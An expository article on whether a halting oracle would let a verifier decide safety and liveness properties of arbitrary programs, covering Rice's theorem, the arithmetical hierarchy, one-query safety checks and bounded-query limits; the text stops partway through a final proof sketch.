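# How much a halting oracle would help verify the safety of arbitrary programs

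## Programs, undecidability and the halting oracle

A halting oracle is an imagined device that takes any computer program and an input for it, and correctly reports whether the program would ever stop. No ordinary program can do this. The idea belongs to computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies which questions a mechanical procedure can settle. It is relevant to program verification, the practice of establishing that a program meets a requirement before anyone relies on it. Often the requirement concerns safety, for example that a controller must never open two valves at once. All such work is limited because no procedure can always determine correctly what an arbitrary program will do. The usual proofs of that limit rest on the halting problem, which raises the question of how much of the limit would remain for a verifier with a halting oracle.

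In this theory, a program is a finite text in some general-purpose language, and it runs with no limit on time or memory. A procedure decides a yes-or-no question about programs if it gives the correct answer in every case after finitely many steps. To confirm the question, a procedure only has to eventually output yes in exactly the cases where the answer is yes, and it may run forever when the answer is no.

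### The halting problem

We can confirm that a program halts by running it and waiting. We can also tell that some programs will never halt, because they return to an earlier configuration and so are in a loop. But there is no general way to recognise a program that runs forever without repeating a configuration. In *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, Hamkins and Nenu (2024) describe a program that searches for ever larger pairs of twin primes (primes that differ by two) and prints a digit for each new pair. If the pairs run out, the program prints nothing more, but it keeps testing larger numbers and never enters a loop.

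No program can correctly decide, for every program p and input x, whether p halts on x. To prove this, suppose that some program H could. Then we could write another program q that uses H as a subroutine. Given the text of a program p, q runs H to find out whether p halts on its own text. If H outputs yes, q loops forever, and if H outputs no, q halts. When q is given its own text, it therefore loops if H outputs that it halts, and halts if H outputs that it doesn't. H is wrong about q in both cases, which contradicts the assumption that H is always correct, so H cannot exist.

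The argument does not depend on how H works, so cleverer analysis of code does not get round it. As Hamkins and Nenu point out, it holds for essentially any notion of computation, including machines with an oracle. It also implies that no procedure can confirm non-halting for every program that runs forever. If one could, a program could alternate its steps with those of the procedure that confirms halting, and one of the two would eventually output yes. That would decide the halting problem. Pérez-Acle (2026) builds a series of impossibility results on the fact that non-halting cannot be confirmed in general, in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*.

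Textbooks usually credit the theorem to Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but Hamkins and Nenu found neither the word "halt" nor the self-referential proof in it. Turing designed his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a real number, and the main question he proved undecidable was whether a given machine prints infinitely many digits. The familiar proof appears in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook, and Martin Davis named the "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, because he also showed that no machine can decide whether a program ever prints a given symbol, which is essentially the halting problem. The history matters here because Turing's main question is strictly harder than the halting problem.

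### Rice's theorem

Halting is only one question about what programs do. A property of programs is behavioural if it depends only on what a program does and not on how its code is written, and it is nontrivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that no program decides any nontrivial behavioural property, a result now called Rice's theorem. A program accepts an input if it halts on it with the answer yes. *Oracles and Self-Reference*, a set of MIT lecture slides, lists accepting the input 0, accepting no input and accepting every input as examples of such properties. The number of internal states a machine has is not behavioural, and anyone can read it off the machine's description.

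The standard proof turns a decider for such a property into a decider for halting. Let P be a nontrivial behavioural property, and let z be a program that runs forever on every input without any visible action. Suppose that z lacks P. (If z has P, the same argument applies to the property of lacking P, which is decidable exactly when P is.) Since P is nontrivial, some program q has it. For any program e and input w, we can mechanically write a new program r, without running it. Whatever its own input, r first simulates e on w without any visible action and then, if the simulation finishes, behaves exactly as q would. If e halts on w, then after a delay r does what q does, so r has P. If e never halts on w, r stays silent forever, like z, so r lacks P. A program that decided P could therefore determine whether e halts on w by examining r. No program can do that for every e and w, so no program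 decides P.

Pérez-Acle applies this construction to any rule that judges programs by their visible actions, and reaches a stronger conclusion. No procedure can even confirm that a program falls on the same side of the rule as the silent program, because a program that has done nothing so far may still act later.

Which requirements the theorem covers depends on what counts as behaviour. In the version in MIT's slides, behaviour means only which inputs a program accepts. "Halts on every input" is then not a behavioural property, because rejecting an input and looping on it count as the same behaviour. Pérez-Acle includes returned answers among the visible actions, and the theorem then covers the requirement that a program answer every input. Even this broader definition excludes running time. The program r matches q only after a delay of unknown length, so the proof does not apply to a requirement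 such as "answers input 0 within a thousand steps", which one can check by running the program for a thousand steps.

Rice's theorem does not rule out verifying particular programs. It concerns arbitrary programs, and Rice himself added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions." Requiring programs to halt does not help much, though. Rice considered programs that list a set of numbers, and showed that properties of the listed set remain undecidable even for programs that halt on every input. They remain undecidable even for the primitive recursive functions, calculations in which every loop has a bound fixed before it starts. The theorem also concerns only exact verdicts, so its proof does not rule out a useful checker that sometimes answers "don't know."

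### The oracle

Turing introduced oracles in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, which he submitted in May 1938. He supposed that mathematicians had some unspecified means of solving a certain class of problems, "a kind of oracle as it were", and said nothing about its nature except that it "cannot be a machine". He then considered machines that work in the usual way but can also refer questions of that class to the oracle.

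The halting oracle, K for short, is an imaginary device that, given any ordinary program and any input, answers correctly in one step whether the run ever stops. "Ordinary" means that the program has no access to K itself. No known device is a halting oracle, and MIT's lecture introduces oracle machines on a slide with the words "Now leaving reality for a moment". The notion is still well defined, because every run of an ordinary program either stops or does not, so each question put to K has a correct answer.

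Apart from its access to K, a verifier with K is an ordinary program. It must reach its verdict after finitely many steps, so it can make only finitely many queries to K, though each query can depend on earlier answers. Such a verifier can decide whether any given program p accepts the input 0, which Rice's theorem shows no ordinary program can do. It first asks K whether p halts on 0. If p does not halt, it does not accept. If p does halt, the verifier can run it to completion and check whether it accepts.

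However, no program with access to K can decide whether every program with access to K halts. If one could, we could build the contrary program q as before, now with access to K, and running it on its own text would produce the same contradiction. Deciding halting for all programs that use K requires a stronger oracle, the second-level oracle K′. K′ in turn cannot decide halting for all programs that use K′, and so on without end.

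### Counting alternations

Logicians sort undecidable questions by how many times "there is" and "for all" alternate in the simplest statement of the question. The sorting starts from checkable features, which are those an ordinary program can decide once all the numbers involved are fixed. For example, "Program p halts on input 0 within n steps" is checkable because an ordinary program can run p on input 0 for n steps and see whether it halts. In the table, R stands for any checkable feature.

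| Level | Form of the question | Example, for a program p |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | Is there an n such that R(n)? | Does p halt on input 0? |
| Π1 | Does R(n) hold for all n? | Does p accept no input at all? |
| Σ2 | Is there an n such that for all m, R(n, m)? | Does p accept only finitely many inputs? |
| Π2 | For every n, is there an m such that R(n, m)? | Does p halt on every input? |

The names are read "sigma-one", "pi-one" and so on. The pattern continues to Σ3, Π3 and beyond, and all the levels together form the arithmetical hierarchy.

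A question's level in the arithmetical hierarchy depends on how often its quantifiers alternate, not on how many it has. For example, p accepts no input if, for every input and every number of steps, p has not accepted that input within that many steps. A single number can code both the input and the number of steps, so the two "for all"s count as one and the question is Π1. The order of the quantifiers matters much more than their number. Mayr (2025), in *Arithmetical Hierarchy*, suggests imagining a game in which one player picks the "there is" values and an opponent picks the "for all" values. To show that p halts on every input, the player waits for the opponent to name an input and then replies with a number of steps. To show that p accepts only finitely many inputs, the player must first name a bound, and the opponent can then search beyond it for an accepted input.

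Negation turns a Σ2 statement into a Π2 statement and vice versa, so if a yes answer has one form, the no answer has the other.

A question is Δ2 if it has both a Σ2 form and a Π2 form. These are exactly the questions that K decides. Hadzilacos (2025) proves a general theorem that includes this result in *The arithmetic hierarchy*.

Suppose a question is Δ2. In its Σ2 form, the question is whether there is an n such that R(n, m) holds for all m. For any given n, K can be used to check whether R(n, m) holds for all m, by querying whether a program that tries m = 0, 1, 2 and so on, stopping at the first failure, ever halts. A program with K can therefore try each n in turn and confirm a yes if that is the right answer. Because the question also has a Π2 form, its negation has a Σ2 form, and a similar search can confirm a no. If the program alternates between the two searches, one of them must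 succeed.

Now suppose instead that some program with K decides the question. If its verdict is yes, its run was finite, so there is a finite transcript of every step, every query to K and every answer. An ordinary program can check the steps. It can also check each "halts" answer if the transcript records how many steps the queried program takes to stop. It can't confirm the "never halts" answers, each of which claims that for all t, a certain program is still running after t steps. Finitely many such claims combine into a single "for all". So the verdict is yes exactly when there is a transcript such that, for all t, no check up to t fails, which is a Σ2 form. The same reasoning applied to the verdict no gives the Π2 form.

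Hadzilacos gives the example of whether p accepts exactly one input, a Δ2 question that K makes decidable. Without K, no procedure can confirm every yes, since a second accepted input may still turn up, or every no, since the first may take a long time to find. With K, two queries are enough. The first is whether a search that tries more and more inputs for longer and longer, until it finds one that p accepts, would halt. If it would not, the answer is no. If it would, we run the search to find the input, then ask K whether a search for a different accepted input would halt. The answer is yes if this second search would not halt.

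K may be able to decide a question written with two alternating quantifiers, because the question may have a simpler equivalent form. The standard way to rule this out is to show that the question is complete for its level, meaning that it belongs to the level and an ordinary program can translate every other question of the level into it without changing the answers. Halting is complete for Σ1, since "is there an n such that R(n)?" translates into whether a program that tries each n in turn, and stops at the first success, ever halts. Hamkins and Nenu show that Turing's 1936 question, whether a program prints infinitely many digits, is complete for Π2. To translate "for every n, is there an m such that R(n, m)?", we can use a program that searches for a suitable m for n = 0, prints a digit when it finds one, then does the same for n = 1, and so on. This program prints infinitely many digits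 exactly if the answer is yes.

If K decided a question complete for Σ2, it would decide every Σ2 question, including whether a program that uses K ever halts. K cannot decide that, so it decides no question that is complete for Σ2 and, by negation, none that is complete for Π2. Hadzilacos proves that "does p accept only finitely many inputs?" is complete for Σ2, so K cannot decide it. The oracle Turing described in 1938 answered questions of the Π2 form, so the first oracle in the literature had the power of K′ and was stronger than K.

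### Safety and liveness

Software engineers sort requirements differently. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, distinguished safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. In one of his examples, the safety property is that a process never adds a message to a full buffer. An example of a liveness property is that a program terminates when its input is correct. Lamport (2024), in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, traces this distinction to Robert Floyd's 1967 work on single-process programs, which involved proving that a program stops only with a correct result and that it does stop. Lamport needed something more general because few of the multiprocess algorithms that interested him were supposed to stop.

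*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formally defines safety and liveness. A run is an infinite sequence of states (if the program stops, its last state repeats forever), a property is a set of runs, and a program has the property if all its runs belong to the set. A property P is a safety property if every run outside P begins with a finite sequence of states that can't be continued to a run in P. By the end of that sequence, the bad thing has happened and can't be undone. An example is the requirement that two processes are never in their critical sections (the parts of their code that only one may execute at a time) at once. P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be continued to a run in P, so it is never too late for the good thing to happen. An example is the requirement that every request eventually receives service. Many requirements are neither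 safety nor liveness properties, but Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

Safety is a kind of requirement on a program's runs, whereas Π1 is the logical form of a question about the program. Alpern and Schneider's definition of safety requires a definite point by which a violation has occurred, but not that any machine be able to recognise it. Safety and Π1 therefore match only under further conditions. Liveness does not mark the limit of what K can decide, since "p halts on input 0" is a liveness requirement and K settles it by definition.

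Rice's theorem also does not distinguish the behavioural properties that K would decide from those it would not, because it treats all nontrivial ones alike. For example, K would decide whether a program accepts exactly one input but not whether it accepts only finitely many, although no ordinary program can decide either.

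## Deciding that a program never does a forbidden thing

Rice's theorem shows that no ordinary program can decide whether an arbitrary program ever takes a given forbidden action. A verifier with a halting oracle can decide this with a single query, as long as a program can recognise the forbidden action when it happens.

### The one-query check

One example of a forbidden event is overwriting the boot sector, the part of a disk from which a computer starts. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) uses a ban on this as an example of a security policy. For any program p, input x and number of steps t, an ordinary program can run p on x for t steps and check whether the event has happened.

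The verifier mechanically writes a search program s from the text of p, and s works in rounds. In round n, s takes the first n inputs from a fixed list of all inputs and runs p on each of them for n steps. If the bad event happens in any of these runs, s stops and outputs the input and the step. Otherwise it goes on to round n + 1. The rounds are necessary because p might run forever on the first input without the bad event happening, and s would then never get to the second. With rounds, s eventually covers every combination of an input and a number of steps, so it halts if and only if the bad event happens on some input.

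The verifier queries K, without running s, to determine whether s ever halts. K's answer is correct because s is an ordinary program. If s halts, p is unsafe, and the verifier can then run s, which is certain to stop, to find an input and a step at which the violation occurs. If s never halts, p is safe on every input, however long it runs.

Some programs, such as operating systems, take input as they run and never finish. Hamlen and colleagues model them with an infinite input tape, which holds everything unknown in advance, including what users type and the results of nondeterministic choices. No program can list all infinite inputs, but p can read only finitely many symbols before a violation, so s can list and try finite beginnings of inputs instead.

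### A program whose safety is an open problem

Pérez-Acle gives the example of a short, easily understood program that checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The safe stays closed forever if and only if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742.

Testing does not settle whether the program is safe, since nobody has found a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture below 4 × 10^18. Pérez-Acle's longest test covered every even number up to 2,000,004 and found no violation. The same kind of test can catch a violation that comes early enough. When he replaced the conjecture with the false claim that every square is below one million, the test detected the violation at step 1,001.

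Goldbach's conjecture is still open. In September 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* that the AI model GPT-6 Astra had proved the weaker statement that every even number above 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. Every prime is such a number, but so are 8 and 12, which have three prime factors each. The result therefore doesn't show that the safe stays closed.

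A verifier with K can settle the matter without number theory by asking K whether a search for an even number that breaks the conjecture ever halts. If it does, the conjecture is false and the program will open the safe. Otherwise, the conjecture is true and the program will never open it.

The newsletter Computer Things, in *Turing kicked us out of Heaven* (2023), presents the same search as working code and concludes that if the halting problem were solvable, anyone with a computer "could prove Goldbach's conjecture in an afternoon". "Prove" would be the right word if an ordinary program decided halting, because a record of its run, together with a proof that the program is always correct, would be a proof of the conjecture that others could check. K is not a program and leaves no record of how it arrived at an answer, so it would settle whether the conjecture is true without providing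 a proof.

### Verdicts without proofs

The Riemann hypothesis has the same form. It concerns the zeta function, which is closely related to how the prime numbers are distributed, and states that all the function's zeros, apart from one well-understood family, lie on a particular line in the complex plane. If any other zero lay off the line, a sufficiently precise calculation could confirm that some small rectangle away from the line contains it. We can therefore write a program that checks more and more rectangles with increasing precision, and opens a safe if it confirms such a zero. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly if this program never opens the safe.

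On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *Quanta Magazine*'s column *Transformation* reported that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein finished checking the proof the day after its release. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker found no errors. An ordinary verifier can now certify that the zero-hunting program is safe by checking this proof, without K.

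The proof does not yet explain much. Maksym Radziwill, a mathematician at New York University, objected in Quanta Magazine that it does not answer the question "why?" at all. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but does not derive one of the bounds it needs. Still, anyone who doubts the result can run the Lean check again, whereas a verdict from K comes with nothing to check. But K gives a verdict on every program, while the Lean proof covers only programs whose safety follows from the Riemann hypothesis.

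No proof system could match K's coverage. If every safe program, and no unsafe one, had a safety proof that an ordinary program could check, then searching for that proof would eventually confirm that any safe program is safe. Because the silent program is safe, this would contradict Pérez-Acle's result that no procedure can confirm the side of a rule that contains the silent program.

He also shows how to construct a safe program that a given proof system cannot prove safe. For any system of checkable proofs that never certifies an unsafe program, let q be a program that searches for a proof, in this system, that q itself is safe, and opens the safe if it finds one. (A standard theorem allows a program to refer to its own text.) If such a proof existed, q would find it and open the safe, and the system would have certified an unsafe program. So no such proof exists, and q searches forever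 without opening the safe.

We have shown that q is safe, but our argument assumes that the proof system never certifies an unsafe program, and the system cannot use that assumption to certify q. A stronger system may certify q, but the same construction then produces another safe program that the stronger system cannot certify. These programs need not be long. Pérez-Acle built q for four simple certifiers, and each version was less than 950 characters longer than its certifier. K would classify all of these programs correctly, because they are ordinary programs.

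### A perfect safety checker would decide halting

The one-query check shows that K is enough to decide safety. No weaker device is enough. Suppose a device S correctly reports, for every ordinary program, whether it ever opens the safe. As in the proof of Rice's theorem, we can take any program e and input w and write a new program that silently simulates e on w, then opens the safe if the simulation finishes. Using S to check whether the new program opens the safe tells us whether e halts on w, so S can answer any question that K can.

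K and S are therefore equally strong, meaning that a verifier with either one can decide the same questions. A perfect checker for even one simple prohibition, if it worked on all programs, could be used to solve the halting problem. Hamlen and colleagues state the equivalence in general terms, writing that assuring that a program never exhibits a prohibited event "is equivalent to solving the Halting Problem".

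One query to K can replace one query to S, and vice versa. Other equivalences can take more queries. For example, MIT's lecture describes an oracle that reports whether a program accepts an input. To decide whether the program halts on that input, we first ask whether it accepts. If it doesn't, we swap the program's "accept" and "reject" outcomes and ask again. The program halts if either answer is yes.

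The program that simulates e on w ignores its own input. S would therefore be just as strong if it covered only what programs do on the input 0, which is how Pérez-Acle defines safety. For a verifier with K, checking every input is no harder than checking one.

Pérez-Acle also proves that safety is complete for Π1. Safety is a Π1 question because p is safe if, for every t, p has not taken the forbidden action within t steps. We can translate any other Π1 question, "does R(n) hold for all n?", into a question about safety by writing a program that tests R(0), R(1), R(2) and so on, and takes the forbidden action at the first failure. Each test finishes because R is checkable, so the program reaches every n unless it finds a failure first. It is therefore safe exactly if R(n) holds for all n. The Goldbach program is an example of this translation, where R(n) is the claim that the nth even number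 above 2 is the sum of two primes.

Not every famous open problem becomes a safety question in this way. Computer Things also lists P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. It proposes a program that goes through all candidate algorithms and uses a halting detector to test whether each one is always fast enough, but a footnote withdraws the claim. Because the program consults the halting detector, it is not an ordinary program, and K need not correctly determine whether it halts.

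### What the verifier must be able to recognise

The one-query check works only if a program can recognise the bad event from a finite part of the run. Alpern and Schneider's definition of a safety property does not guarantee this.

Hamlen and colleagues consider policies that require every possible run of a program to satisfy a safety property. They add the missing condition that an ordinary program must be able to decide whether a given finite stretch of a run is acceptable.

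They use the requirement that a program eventually halt to show that this last condition matters. In their model, the record of each run begins with the text of the program, so a detector with unlimited powers could determine from the text that the program will never halt and reject the run at its first event. Every violation would then show up within a finite part of the run, and the requirement would count as a safety property even though no ordinary program can act as this detector.

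With the condition in place, the policies are exactly the Π1 properties of programs, a result that Hamlen and colleagues credit to Viswanathan and prove again for their own model. Every such policy is Π1 because a search through all finite stretches of a program's runs will eventually find an unacceptable one if it exists. For the converse, take any Π1 property. Some program v halts when given the text of a program that lacks the property, and runs forever when given the text of one that has it. We count a stretch of n events as unacceptable if v halts within n steps on the program text at the start of the record. This is checkable, and a program has an unacceptable stretch exactly when it lacks the property.

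A verifier with K can work under a slightly weaker condition, that a program can confirm the bad event when it occurs, even if it can't always rule the event out. The search can run many attempts at confirmation in parallel and stop when one succeeds. But if no program can confirm the event, as with a vague prohibition on causing harm, the search has no defined stopping condition.

K also can't make up for missing information. Hamlen and colleagues explain that a mechanism may fail to enforce a policy because it can't observe the relevant events, or because it lacks the computational power to prevent a violation using the information it has. K helps only with computational power. For example, if a program's text and inputs don't determine whether a valve is open, K can't establish that the valve stays closed.

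Within these limits, K decides before p runs whether p will ever commit a violation. A monitor that watches p and intervenes just before a violation can't tell us in advance whether one would ever occur.

### Crashes, deadlocks and wrong answers

Many common requirements meet the condition. A crash, such as a division by zero or an attempt to read past the end of a list, happens at a particular step, and a program that simulates p can detect it. One query therefore decides whether p can ever crash in one of these ways.

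A deadlock is a state in which several processes are all waiting for one another, so none can continue. If p has finitely many processes, a program can inspect a state of p and check whether any process can take a step. Whether a deadlock occurs may depend on the order in which the processes take turns, so the search treats this order as part of the input and tries every finite sequence of turns. If K answers that the search never halts, no order of turns leads to a deadlock.

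Partial correctness requires that if a program stops, its answer is right, so the bad event is stopping with a wrong answer. For a program that sorts a list, a checker can verify that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. K can then decide whether the program ever returns a wrong result, however long it runs first, because the search covers every number of steps. A program that loops forever on every input is also partially correct, because it never gives a wrong answer.

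A verifier can combine several prohibitions in one query, using a search that stops at the first violation of any of them. It may need more queries if the requirement also includes something that must happen, for example that p never deletes a file but does display a warning when run on input 0. Pérez-Acle shows that K decides every property built from finitely many confirmable properties with "and", "or" and "not". The verifier uses one query for each confirmable property and combines the answers. In the example, it asks whether p ever deletes a file and whether p ever displays the warning on input 0. The requirement holds if the first answer is no and the second is yes.

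### Reachable states and the strongest invariant

A program's state is everything that determines how it continues, including the values of its variables and its position in the code. K can decide whether p can reach any given state, just as it can decide whether p can crash. A search continues until it finds a run that reaches the state, and K reports whether the search halts.

The usual way to prove safety without an oracle is to find an invariant, a condition that holds in every state the program can reach. If no bad state meets the condition, the program is safe. For example, a program might have a counter that starts at 0 and increases by 2 on each pass through a loop. "The counter is even" is an invariant, and it shows that the counter never equals 7. "The counter is not negative" is also an invariant, but it does not rule out 7. The strongest invariant is "the program can reach this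 state", since any other invariant must allow every reachable state. If the program is safe, this invariant excludes every bad state.

A verifier without an oracle has to find an invariant that excludes the bad states and is simple enough to reason about. K lets it test any state directly against the strongest invariant. The verifier can also check whether any other checkable condition is an invariant with one query, which asks whether a search for a reachable state that violates the condition ever halts.

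K does not give a simple description of the reachable states, though, and it cannot decide in general whether a proposed condition is the strongest invariant. A condition is the strongest invariant only if, for every state that meets it, there is a run that reaches that state. This is a Π2 statement, and we can translate the question of whether a program halts on every input into a question of this kind.

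### Checking many programs at once

A verifier can find out whether any of 1,000 programs is unsafe with a single query. It writes a program that runs the 1,000 searches for violations side by side and halts as soon as one of them finds a violation, then asks K whether this program halts. The same method works for an infinite list of programs if an ordinary program can generate the list, because the combined search can add another program in each round.

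The verifier can find out which of the 1,000 programs are unsafe with ten queries to K, instead of asking about each search separately. MIT's lecture poses the smallest interesting case as a puzzle about determining, with only two queries, which of three programs halt. The lecture slides *Bounded Queries in Recursion Theory* solve the puzzle and generalise the solution.

For any number i, we can write a program that runs all 1,000 searches side by side and halts once i of them have halted. This program halts if and only if at least i of the 1,000 programs are unsafe, so the verifier can find the exact number of unsafe programs by asking K about different values of i in a binary search. Ten questions are enough, because there are 1,001 possible numbers, from 0 to 1,000, and ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 1,024. If the number is 37, the verifier runs all 1,000 searches until 37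 of them have halted. The programs in which those searches found violations are unsafe, and the other 963 are safe because no more searches will ever halt.

Nine queries are not enough, even with a stronger oracle that also answers yes or no. The slides fully prove the simplest case, that one query cannot always determine which of two programs halt.

Suppose one query could do this for any two programs d and e. We could then do without the oracle by running the method twice, once assuming the answer is yes and once assuming it is no. This gives two ordinary programs, A and B. For each pair d and e, at least one of A and B outputs the truth about both.

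- For every d, there is some e such that A and B both give an output and agree about d. We can then decide whether any d halts by searching for such an e. Since A or B is right and they agree, what they output about d is true.
- For some particular d, there is no such e. We fix this d and build into a new program the fact of whether it halts. Given any e, the new program runs A and B until one of them outputs the truth about d. The other can't also do so, because then they would agree about d. So the one that did must be the one that is right about both programs, and its output about e is true.

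In either case an ordinary program would decide the halting problem, which is impossible. The general proof also replaces the queries with all their possible answers. Nine queries have 512 possible sequences of answers, so they would give 512 ordinary programs, at least one of which is always right. According to the slides, this is impossible when there are 512 or more programs to classify. The result also applies to safety because each question about halting translates into one about safety, and vice versa.

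With 1,000 queries, the verifier can classify every program without running any of the searches, but with ten, it has to wait until every search that will find a violation has done so. There is no computable limit on how long that could take. The ten-query method also depends more heavily on K being right. If wrong answers led the verifier to count 38 unsafe programs when there were only 37, it would wait forever for one more search to halt. According to the slides, a method that must always finish, even when some of the answers are wrong, needs as many queries as there are programs.

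## Why the oracle cannot decide that a program always eventually responds

A program that does nothing obeys every prohibition. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, describe a specification that forbids two processes from being in their critical sections at once but doesn't require that each process eventually enters its own. A program that never lets any process enter would meet this specification. Ruling out such programs takes a liveness requirement, and for many liveness requirements, K is not enough to decide whether a program meets them.

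The halting oracle K can decide some questions about whether a program p eventually reaches a goal. Suppose p is deterministic, so its text and input determine its whole run, and suppose a program can recognise when p reaches the goal. Whether p ever reaches the goal on one particular input is then a Σ1 question, which K decides with one query. One query is also enough for any finite list of inputs. The verifier writes a program that runs p on each input in turn, moving to the next when p reaches the goal and halting after the last, and asks K whether this program halts. The difficulty arises when the list of inputs is infinite.

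### Answering every input

Pérez-Acle studies the requirement that a program p eventually return a valid answer on every input, with no deadline and no standard for how good the answer is. The program meets this requirement if, for every input n, there is a t such that p returns a valid answer within t steps. Whether it does is a Π2 question, because t may depend on n.

The one-query check for safety does not work for this property, because a search for an input that p never answers has no point at which to stop. However long p has run on an input without answering, it may still answer. A search that instead waits for p to answer every input never finishes, even if p is correct.

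Pérez-Acle rules out a simpler form of the question, which K might have been able to decide, by showing that response on every input is complete for Π2. For any question of the form "for every n, is there an m such that R(n, m)?", we can write a program r that, on input n, tests R(n, 0), R(n, 1), R(n, 2) and so on, and returns 0 at the first success. Then r responds to input n exactly when a suitable m exists, so it responds to every input exactly when the answer to the original question is yes.

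For example, let r search for a pair of twin primes above its input n. Then r answers every input if and only if there are infinitely many twin primes. K can determine whether there is a pair above any given n, but each query covers only one n. The Goldbach program was easier because a single counterexample would disprove the conjecture.

We can also show directly that if a verifier with K could decide whether a program always eventually responds, it could solve the halting problem for programs that use K. Let v be any program that uses K. We write an ordinary program r that takes as input a possible transcript of a complete run of v, like those used earlier to show that K decides only Δ2 questions. First, r checks the steps and the "halts" answers, and responds at once if it finds an error. Any remaining errors must be in the "never halts" answers, so r runs the programs said never to halt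 side by side, and responds as soon as one of them halts.

If v never halts, every supposed transcript of it halting contains an error, which r eventually finds, so r answers every input. If v does halt, the true transcript contains no error, so r runs forever on it. Deciding whether r answers every input would therefore decide whether v halts, which no program with K can do for every v.

### One level above testing

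A verifier with K can confirm that a program p fails to respond to some input. It asks K whether p answers input 0, then input 1, and so on, and stops at the first no. *Computational hardness of the uniform halting problem*, a question and answer on the site Codidact, describes this loop. If p answers every input, the loop never ends. No other method using K can confirm response for every program that always responds. If one could, the verifier could alternate it with the loop and always reach a verdict, but K is not enough to decide this question for every program.

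Pérez-Acle uses two small programs to show that, without K, no procedure can confirm either that a program answers every input or that it fails to answer some input. The first program, given n, simulates program e on input w for n steps, then loops forever if e has halted and answers otherwise. It answers every input if and only if e never halts on w, so confirming that it always answers would confirm that e never halts on w. The second program ignores its own input, simulates e on w, and answers if the simulation finishes. It fails to answer if and only if e never halts on w, so confirming that it fails would also confirm that e never halts on w.

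| Verifier | "Never does a forbidden thing" | "Answers every input" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary program | Confirms violations only | Confirms neither side |
| Program with K | Decides | Confirms violations only |
| Program with K′ | Decides | Decides |

K′ can decide whether a program always eventually responds. A program that uses K can search for an input that never gets a response, which halts only if it finds one, and K′ can determine whether that search ever halts.

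A verifier with K can thus check response only in the way that ordinary testing checks safety. It eventually finds every violation, but a long search that finds none does not prove that there are none. Response violations are also harder to confirm. Anyone can confirm a safety violation by running the program on the offending input, but if K reports that p never answers input 37, running p on 37 shows only that p has not answered yet.

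### Infinitely often and eventually forever

Servers and controllers are meant to run forever, so a requirement on them may concern a single infinite run. Manna and Pnueli classify requirements on runs by how often a good thing happens, where a finite beginning of the run is enough to show that it has happened. Safety requires it to happen always, a guarantee at least once, and recurrence infinitely often. Lamport's example of recurrence, in *Session 9 Liveness*, part of a tutorial on describing algorithms, is that two processes should each be in their critical sections infinitely many times. Persistence requires the good thing to hold continuously from some point on, as when a network's routing tables eventually stop changing.

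For a deterministic program, these requirements have the following levels.

| Requirement | On one input | On every input |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: always | Π1 | Π1 |
| Guarantee: at least once | Σ1 | Π2 |
| Recurrence: infinitely often | Π2 | Π2 |
| Persistence: always from some point on | Σ2 | Π3 |

K decides the three Σ1 and Π1 entries and none of the others. It cannot decide recurrence even for a single run with no input. An example is Turing's 1936 question of whether a machine prints infinitely many digits, which is Π2-complete. K cannot decide persistence either, because a condition fails to persist exactly when violations of it recur.

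K lets a verifier confirm that a persistence requirement holds or that a recurrence requirement fails. To confirm persistence, the verifier asks K, for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, whether the condition ever fails after step n. The first "no" confirms that the condition persists, but if violations keep recurring, the verifier goes on asking forever. To confirm that recurrence fails, the verifier asks in the same way whether the desired event ever happens after step n, and the first "no" shows that it happens only finitely often.

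"Every request eventually gets a response" is also Π2 on a single run, since for every step with a request there must be a later step with a response. K cannot decide it, because recurrence is the special case in which every step counts as a request.

Requiring persistence on every input adds another "for every" in front of "there is", and even K′ cannot decide the resulting Π3 question. For a single run, K can decide any finite combination of safety and guarantee requirements. These combinations form a class called obligation, which the lecture slides *CS256/Winter 2009 Lecture #5* (Manna, 2009) list as closed under "and", "or" and "not". If a program has several processes, its liveness may also depend on a fair scheduler, which can make the question even harder.

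### A test using finite parts

A general test covers many requirements at once, which avoids the labour of a separate completeness proof for each. For this test, a program's behaviour is the set of inputs it accepts.

Suppose some program accepts an infinite set A that has a certain property, while no finite subset of A has it. Then K cannot decide which programs have the property. The same is true if A lacks the property and every finite subset of A has it. This test follows from a lemma that Hay proved for a broader kind of set in *Rice Theorems for D.R.E. Sets* (1975). Johnson extended the lemma to a range of cases that includes ordinary programs in *Rice Theorems for Σₙ⁻¹ Sets* (1977).

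The proof starts from the question of whether a program x halts on infinitely many inputs, which K cannot decide. The answer on Codidact sketches how to translate any Π2 question "for every n, is there an m such that R(n, m)?" into this one. On input u, the translated program searches for such an m for each n below u in turn, and halts once it has found them all. If the answer to the Π2 question is yes, the program halts on every input. If some n has no such m, the program runs forever on every input above n, so it halts on only finitely many inputs.

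Let a be a program that accepts exactly the members of A. Given the text of any program x, we write a program g that runs both a and x on all inputs in rounds. The runs of a produce a list of the members of A. Each time x halts on a new input, g releases the next member of the list. The program g accepts an input exactly if it eventually releases that input.

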